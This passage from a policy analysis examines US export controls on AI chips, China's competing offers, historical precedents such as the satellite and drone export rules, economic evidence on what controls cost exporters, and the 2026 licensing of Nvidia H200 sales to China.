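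A start-up in Nairobi can use such a service without waiting for Huawei to ship anything. But the start-up's data may end up in China, and Huawei can close its account as easily as Microsoft could. The service won't do much to reassure a government that wants its own data center after the events of June 2026.

### Running models without the best chips

Many buyers don't need the best chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and one faulty chip can hold up the rest. Running a finished model is easier to divide among chips, because separate groups can serve different users. An operator with slower chips can install more of them and pay a larger electricity bill.

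According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese labs still train their models largely on Nvidia chips, but use a larger proportion of Chinese chips to run them. A health ministry that only wants to run a model such as Qwen, not train one, could also use Chinese chips.

A buyer might also need relatively few chips. The 600 that Huawei offered Egypt for running models would be enough for at least some government offices. But memory often limits how fast a chip can run a large model, so the memory shortage affects Huawei even in this easier market.

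The gap is much wider for frontier training. The Abu Dhabi campus would reportedly receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Replacing those would take two to five million of Huawei's Ascend chips, several times the number of 910Cs that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. Huawei hopes to make training on its service more reliable with a recovery system meant to keep a job running for 40 days and restart it within 10 minutes of a failure. That would help a customer with a few thousand chips, but it wouldn't give the UAE another source for 500,000 a year.

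American leverage should therefore last longest over the largest clusters, which are also the ones Heim and O'Keefe mainly want to put under safety rules. Washington will have more trouble using chips to influence how Egypt regulates AI in hospitals or schools, because Egypt could run those services on weaker hardware.

### What else China offers

Huawei can attract buyers with more than its chips. IFP expects China to compete in smaller markets by combining modest numbers of chips with other technology. A country could get mobile networks, cloud services and a small AI cluster from the same Chinese company, and run Chinese open-weight models on American chips in the meantime. Clayton and colleagues describe similar packages in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's program of overseas loans and construction. These packages also give Beijing more leverage, because a borrower that defaults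 risks losing its loans, building projects and access to Chinese goods all at once.

Chinese companies have made many technology deals in the Middle East, but most have been small. Lee cites dozens of agreements with partners in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018, including Alibaba's work on Saudi smart cities and Huawei's 2020 agreement on AI that can read and process Arabic. Many of the deals concern surveillance or city management, and the largest contract with a published value is a $206 million joint venture with SenseTime, a facial recognition company. The deals give Chinese companies local contacts and experience, but don't provide the computing power for a large AI industry.

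China has also created the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. Beijing wants it to help countries coordinate their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. GPPi mentions its launch as one reason for Washington to take AI exports more seriously. A developing country could use the organization to learn from Chinese regulators, but membership doesn't provide chips.

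Beijing may soon attach conditions of its own. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already published in open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. According to ChinaTalk, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

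Under these rules, an Indonesian ministry could keep using a copy of Qwen it had already downloaded. But if it wanted Alibaba to install a restricted closed model in Jakarta, Alibaba would need Beijing's permission. Depending on the final wording, a large Huawei cluster might need a license too. Beijing could then cut the ministry off much as Washington can, though having suppliers in both countries would still help unless both governments cut it off at once.

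### Beijing's case

Chinese officials present their approach as a way to give every country access to AI. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, China argues that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It also says that companies supplying AI abroad should respect the sovereignty of the buyer's country and "strictly abide by" its laws.

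On this view, a license condition about an importing country's AI law is an abuse of market power, even if the law is good. China wants countries to agree on AI rules through the United Nations, where poorer states have a vote. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable under the new controls, and that the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse.

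The argument about access is strong because most countries had no part in writing the American chip rules, and Chinese developers have given away many capable models. Beijing's stated opposition to coercion is less convincing, since it has threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, to pressure other governments. Chinese models also follow Beijing's rules on political content unless someone retrains them. But a government that mainly wants to avoid foreign demands about its AI law may find the Chinese offer attractive, because Beijing at least claims not to make such demands.

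### The campaign against Huawei's 5G equipment

The United States has tried before to keep other countries from buying Huawei's technology. From about 2018 it urged governments to exclude the company from their 5G networks, warning that Beijing could use the equipment for spying or sabotage. The State Department expanded this effort in 2020 as the Clean Network, a group of countries and companies that promised to use trusted suppliers. GPPi describes the results as mixed.

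| Country | What it did about Huawei and 5G | What probably influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Excluded Huawei in 2018 | Its own security assessment |
| United Kingdom | Allowed a limited role in January 2020, then ordered full removal by the end of 2027 | New US controls on Huawei's chip supply |
| Germany | Agreed in 2024 on removal from the core network by the end of 2026, with partial limits elsewhere by the end of 2029 | Security worries, weighed against the cost of replacement |
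| India | Left Huawei out of its 2021 trials | A deadly border clash with China in 2020 |
| Brazil | Endorsed the Clean Network's principles but let phone companies keep using Huawei | Cost, and trade with China |
| United Arab Emirates | Kept Huawei despite American pressure | Existing equipment, and its wish to deal with both powers |
| Malaysia | Chose Sweden's Ericsson for its first 5G network; a second network uses Huawei and ZTE | Its wish to deal with both powers |

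The British case is the most relevant to AI. Britain had resisted American arguments about security and capped Huawei's share of the less sensitive parts of the network at 35 percent. In May 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. British security officials then concluded that they could no longer rely on the company's future products, and the British government reversed its decision within two months. The United States won by making Huawei's equipment a worse choice, and its restrictions on memory and chip-making tools have a similar effect on Ascend chips today.

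Clayton and colleagues argue that when some countries rejected Huawei, it also became less attractive to others, including ones that Washington couldn't pressure directly, because a telecommunications network is worth more when more people use it. This effect was probably limited in 5G, since Huawei and Ericsson equipment follow the same international standard and a phone works with both. It should be stronger for AI chips, because each new user of a platform such as CUDA may write software that others can use. Few foreign programmers will learn to use Huawei's Ascend chips if few countries buy them.

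The United States has a better product to offer in AI than it had in 5G. No large American company made the main 5G radio equipment, so American diplomats had to recommend Ericsson or Nokia, which often charged more than Huawei. American AI chips are the best available, and Huawei can't meet demand for its own even in China.

The UAE's dealings with Washington show how much difference a Chinese alternative can make. When the UAE wanted to buy F-35 fighter jets, Washington pressed it to remove Huawei from its networks as part of the deal. The UAE refused and suspended the talks in December 2021. Two years later, the Emirati AI company G42 was removing its Chinese hardware to keep access to American AI technology. The two decisions aren't fully comparable, because replacing one company's hardware is much easier than rebuilding a national phone network. But G42 also had no Chinese supplier that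 could sell it equally good chips.

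## What export restrictions cost the exporter in sales and innovation

Export restrictions can also weaken the country that imposes them. Critics of US chip controls argue that they cost American companies sales, fund the growth of Chinese competitors, and will eventually reduce US influence over how the world uses AI.

A chip company has to spend very large sums on design before it can sell its first chip, while each further chip costs relatively little to make. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023) argues that the company needs worldwide sales to recover those sums, so losing a big market leaves it less money for research on its next product. The customers it can't serve still need chips and will pay someone else to develop them. CNAS (2020) warned that developing alternatives was getting easier because research spending and technical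 know-how had spread to more countries. Once a competitor's products are good enough, it can sell them in third countries along with its own software and technical conventions.

Any of these steps can fail. The company may find other customers, or already have more money than it can usefully spend on research. The excluded buyers may find no other supplier. The competitor might have grown anyway because its government wanted it to. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* objects to counting lost sales at all. It argues that the position of American companies relative to foreign ones matters more, and that controls can protect it if they also block supplies from other countries.

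### British textile machinery

In 1774 Britain banned exports of machines for making cotton and linen cloth, and it later extended the ban to other textiles. An older law already forbade skilled workers to take their trades abroad. Parliament let workers emigrate freely from 1824 and lifted the machinery ban in 1843.

The technology spread abroad long before that. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and had spinning machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building textile machines in what is now Belgium by about 1800, and his family's business became one of the largest engineering companies in Europe.

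It is harder to show that Britain lost much. In 1834, after 60 years of the ban, it had about 10 million cotton spindles, compared with roughly 2.5 million in France and 1.4 million in the United States. British machine makers complained of losing foreign orders to Belgian and French competitors, but after 1843 they became the main suppliers to cotton mills in much of the world, including India and Japan.

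The ban also wasn't the main reason American mills grew. Slater had memorized the designs, so customs officers couldn't stop him from taking them to America, and the American trade embargo of 1807 and the War of 1812 made local mills profitable by keeping out British cloth.

British cotton mills supported the ban on machine exports because they wanted to deny machines to foreign mills, while machine makers opposed it because they wanted the sales. Selling AI chips to China involves the same conflict, since a shipment to Tencent helps a competitor of American AI developers but also takes an order away from Huawei. Anthropic has supported export controls on the chips, and Nvidia has opposed them.

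### Satellites after 1999

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and American companies helped investigate. Members of Congress feared that this help had improved China's missiles, and Congress passed a law that put communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for weapons exports, from March 1999. A foreign customer then needed American permission for any satellite that contained listed American parts, even one built in France.

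American companies' share of the world market for commercial satellites fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008, according to one widely quoted estimate. According to another, it fell from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. These shares vary widely because companies order only a couple of dozen large satellites in a typical year, and analysts can count either orders or revenue. The Aerospace Industries Association, which represents American manufacturers, estimated in 2012 that the industry had lost $21 billion in satellite revenue between 1999 and 2009.

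The rules clearly drove away some business. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised "ITAR-free" satellites, and China launched one in 2007. But the rules took effect just before the telecommunications boom ended. The satellite phone company Iridium went bankrupt in August 1999, and orders for new satellites dropped. European manufacturers were merging into larger companies with government support, and a strong dollar made American satellites expensive in the early 2000s. Nobody has convincingly separated these causes, and attributing the whole decline to ITAR requires assuming that American companies would otherwise have kept about four-fifths of a market that European governments were determined to enter.

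The European alternative also relied on some controlled American parts. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million for export violations after wrongly classifying controlled parts as unrestricted. Some of those parts were in Thales Alenia's "ITAR-free" satellites, which the company stopped offering. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to ordinary export rules in 2014 but still barred exporting them to China.

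The controls on AI chips carry a similar risk. The foreign direct product rule gives chipmakers outside the United States a reason to look for tools and designs that Washington can't control. Finding them is much harder for an AI chip than it was for a satellite.

### Armed drones

The 35 countries in the Missile Technology Control Regime agree to be very reluctant to export missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. The American MQ-9 Reaper exceeds that limit. For years the United States sold armed Reapers only to the United Kingdom. It turned down requests for armed drones from Jordan and the United Arab Emirates.

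China isn't a member, and by 2018 Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had bought Chinese armed drones. According to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China delivered 282 combat drones to 17 countries in roughly the decade to 2022, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France.

Price is the main rival explanation for China's drone sales. A Chinese Wing Loong reportedly cost $1 million to $2 million, a small fraction of the price of a Reaper, and came with few conditions on its use. Some of China's customers, such as Myanmar, would never have got American approval. Turkey, a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, later sold its cheap TB2 drone to many countries too, so demand for cheap drones was strong regardless of American policy. The American refusals probably mattered most in the Gulf, where buyers could afford Reapers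 and had asked for American drones first. Jordan was so dissatisfied with its Chinese drones that it put them up for sale in 2019.

Of these cases, drones best support the claim that restrictions reduce an exporter's influence over rules. Washington had wanted restraint in drone exports to become normal, but China's sales undermined that effort, and in July 2020 the Trump administration loosened its interpretation of the Missile Technology Control Regime for drones slower than 800 kilometers per hour. This happened because China could supply a usable alternative right away. Huawei has not yet been able to do that with AI chips on any significant scale.

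CEPA's *H200 a perspective on export control failures* argues that tighter controls in the 1980s drove American machine tool manufacturers out of business. But these companies were already losing customers to cheaper Japanese computer-controlled machines early in the decade, before the Toshiba scandal of 1987 led to tighter controls.

### What economists have measured

Early estimates of the cost were forecasts. ITIF (2019) calculated that American companies could lose $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years if new controls cut sales of certain emerging technologies by 5 to 20 percent. ITIF assumed these percentages, so its result doesn't show how much the controls would reduce sales.

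Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership*, used a commercial database to find the American suppliers of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that BIS had put on its restricted lists. They compared each supplier with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after. A gap that opens between the two groups after the listing is probably an effect of the controls. The stock market analysis covers 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022, and the financial results cover 126.

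| Outcome for affected American suppliers | Change after the controls |
|---|---|
| New Chinese customers | Down 60 to 68% |
| Share price, relative to what the market would predict | Down 2.5% within about a month |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average level |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that weren't on any list, perhaps because they feared these customers would pass goods on. They didn't make up the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years. The fall in share prices reduced the average supplier's market value by $857 million and the combined value of all the suppliers by about $130 billion. These figures reflect investors' immediate estimate of all future losses rather than an annual cost.

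These results support the claim about lost sales, but they don't show that research suffered. The main results include capital spending but not research spending, and capital spending held up. Crosignani and colleagues take this as a sign that the controls didn't greatly change companies' long-term investment opportunities.

There is better evidence that excluded buyers fund the exporter's rivals. Chinese companies on the lists formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers didn't fall significantly. Non-US companies that already supplied them earned more revenue, especially those in US-allied countries. For example, Chinese chipmakers bought more machines from ASML until the Dutch government imposed its own controls. This supports the CSIS argument that a control works poorly unless other suppliers join in.

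A newer US Census Bureau working paper, *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), finds wider effects. It studies the restrictions Washington imposed on exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American companies became less likely to sell the restricted goods to Russia, as intended, but they also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries. Their average payroll fell as well. The share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies may now face such costs.

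Neither study shows whether controls are worth having, because neither estimates the value of the security they provide. The findings also may not apply to Nvidia, which has been selling during a shortage, while most companies in these samples were selling in ordinary markets.

### Nvidia before and after the controls

The United States first restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in the autumn of 2022. Nvidia's annual reports give its revenue and research spending before and after the restrictions. The company's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2022 was the last full year before they began.

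| Fiscal year | Revenue | Sales to China, including Hong Kong | China's share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 26% | $5.3 billion |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 21% | $7.3 billion |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion | 17% | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | 13% | $12.9 billion |

In fiscal 2023, Nvidia's total revenue was flat and its sales to China fell by almost a fifth, partly because demand for gaming chips slumped. Nvidia still raised its research spending by 39 percent, which suggests that lost sales in China did not quickly reduce research. Over the next two years, it sold weaker chips in China that it had designed to stay within the export limits. Its sales there tripled, but China's share of its revenue kept falling.

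In April 2025, Washington also began requiring a license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. By the quarter that ended in October 2025, its sales of data center chips to China were "essentially nil", according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025). Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $57 billion, up $10 billion from the previous quarter, Colette Kress, then the chief financial officer, said on NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

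Nvidia isn't short of money for research. In November 2026 it reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, while its operating expenses, which are mostly research, had risen 57 percent to $9.2 billion. In the same quarter it paid shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks, about three times its operating expenses.

Nvidia would probably have earned more with free access to China. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the Chinese market would soon be worth about $50 billion a year. Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew by more than that between 2025 and 2026, rising $58.8 billion.

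Companies that make chip-making equipment are more exposed to lost sales in China than Nvidia is. Applied Materials, a large American equipment maker, got 37 percent of its revenue from China in its 2024 fiscal year. The argument that lost sales shrink research budgets is therefore more plausible for these companies.

### When another buyer is waiting

Losing a sale to an export ban costs a company little if another buyer will pay the same price for the product. In November 2025 Nvidia said that its chips for cloud companies were sold out. The ban then mainly changed who received the chips, since one that couldn't go to Shanghai could go to a data center in Texas.

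Sales to other buyers may not fully replace lost sales to China. The H20 was a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, so Nvidia couldn't easily sell its leftover stock to Microsoft. Other buyers may also pay less, and customers who switched to Huawei may not come back if the shortage ends. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is therefore of little use for estimating what the controls will cost Nvidia if AI spending slows and the company needs Chinese orders to replace those lost elsewhere.

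A chip shortage also changes the case for selling to China, because each chip Nvidia sends to Tencent may leave an American company or a friendly country with one fewer. The US government addressed this concern in its rules when it reopened the Chinese market.

### The January 2026 rule

President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers after meeting Xi Jinping in 2025. The H200 is more powerful than any chip the US government had let Nvidia sell in China since 2022, but a generation behind Nvidia's best. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal of export licenses with case-by-case review. It covers chips that are already on sale in the United States, score below 21,000 on the bureau's measure of processing performance, and can move less than 6,500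 gigabytes a second to and from memory.

The seller has to certify several things:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sale won't delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or use factory capacity needed for them.
- The Chinese buyer will check its customers and block unauthorized remote users.
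- An independent American laboratory will test chips from each shipment before they leave the United States.

Under the volume cap, a company that had shipped 1.2 million H200s to American customers could send at most 600,000 to China. The cap applies to each product separately, so shipments of one eligible chip wouldn't count against the limit for another.

The laboratory tests a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the license allows. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and the US government charges a 25 percent tariff on them when they enter the United States.

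The customer checks would have brought an American security practice into data centers run by Alibaba and Tencent. A Chinese buyer also has to share its security measures with BIS, and the seller has to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The United States has not tried to apply its conditions inside China on this scale with any other AI chip rule.

### 879,000 approvals and a warehouse in Hong Kong

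American companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and the government approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The figures come from normally confidential license records that the committee's chairman published on November 19, 2026. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries for some of its sales.

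According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, 43,000 to Baidu and 4,000 to the carmaker BYD. AMD could sell 75,000 each to DiDi, Kuaishou and subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties.

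The records date from May 11, 2026, and list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". Some have since shipped, but Beijing has kept most of them out. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that China was allowing the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Roughly 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. On November 17 Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief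 executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

Chinese and American rules leave buyers few places to put the chips. Beijing wants most of them kept off the mainland, while BIS still normally refuses licenses for Chinese companies' data centers in other countries. Hong Kong may be acceptable to both, because American export rules treat it as part of China.

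Nvidia hardly needed the sales to China. In August it forecast revenue of about $108 billion for the quarter, assuming none from AI chips for Chinese data centers. It beat that forecast by more than $5 billion even without the $2.4 billion from China. Washington's customer checks depended more on the sales, since they apply only in data centers that receive the chips.

### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

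China was trying to replace foreign chips well before the United States restricted AI chips. In 2014 it set up a national investment fund for the chip industry with about 139 billion yuan, or more than $20 billion. In 2015 it planned to make 70 percent of the chips it used by 2025. Beijing would very likely have kept spending without American controls.

But subsidies hadn't persuaded Chinese AI companies to buy Chinese chips. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia had once held 95 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips. Companies such as Alibaba could buy a better product with better software, so they had little reason to help Huawei improve its own until the controls were imposed. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share had fallen to 50 percent, and in October he said it was zero. He had an obvious interest in making the controls look harmful, but his account fits the behavior of the Chinese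 companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied. Crosignani and colleagues also cite research by Han, Jiang and Mei, which found that US controls encouraged innovation in China.

Controls on finished chips give Huawei customers, but controls on memory and manufacturing equipment limit how many chips it can make for them. Together, these American controls have probably made Chinese companies switch to Chinese chips sooner, while making those chips scarcer and weaker than they would otherwise be.

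Beijing's response to the H200 shows how hard it would now be to reverse the first effect. When Washington offered better chips, China restricted imports even though its own companies were short of computing power. Supporters of the controls can argue that China would have protected Huawei anyway. Critics can answer that Beijing distrusts American supplies because Washington has cut them off several times. Both are probably partly right, and the episode can't show how Beijing would have acted without the controls.

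The timing suggests that the controls made a difference, though. Beijing tolerated Nvidia's dominance for eight years after it set up its chip fund, when Chinese alternatives were much weaker. By 2025 it was discouraging purchases of the H20, and in 2026 it rejected most of the H200s. Huawei's progress made this feasible, and the threat of another American cut-off made it easier to justify to companies such as Tencent that wanted Nvidia's chips.

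American influence outside China depends most on when Huawei will have chips to spare. As long as Chinese customers buy everything Huawei can make, the United States loses little from the controls in Egypt or Malaysia. If sales in its protected home market eventually fund enough factories for Huawei to supply those countries too, the United States will lose much more than Nvidia's current accounts suggest.
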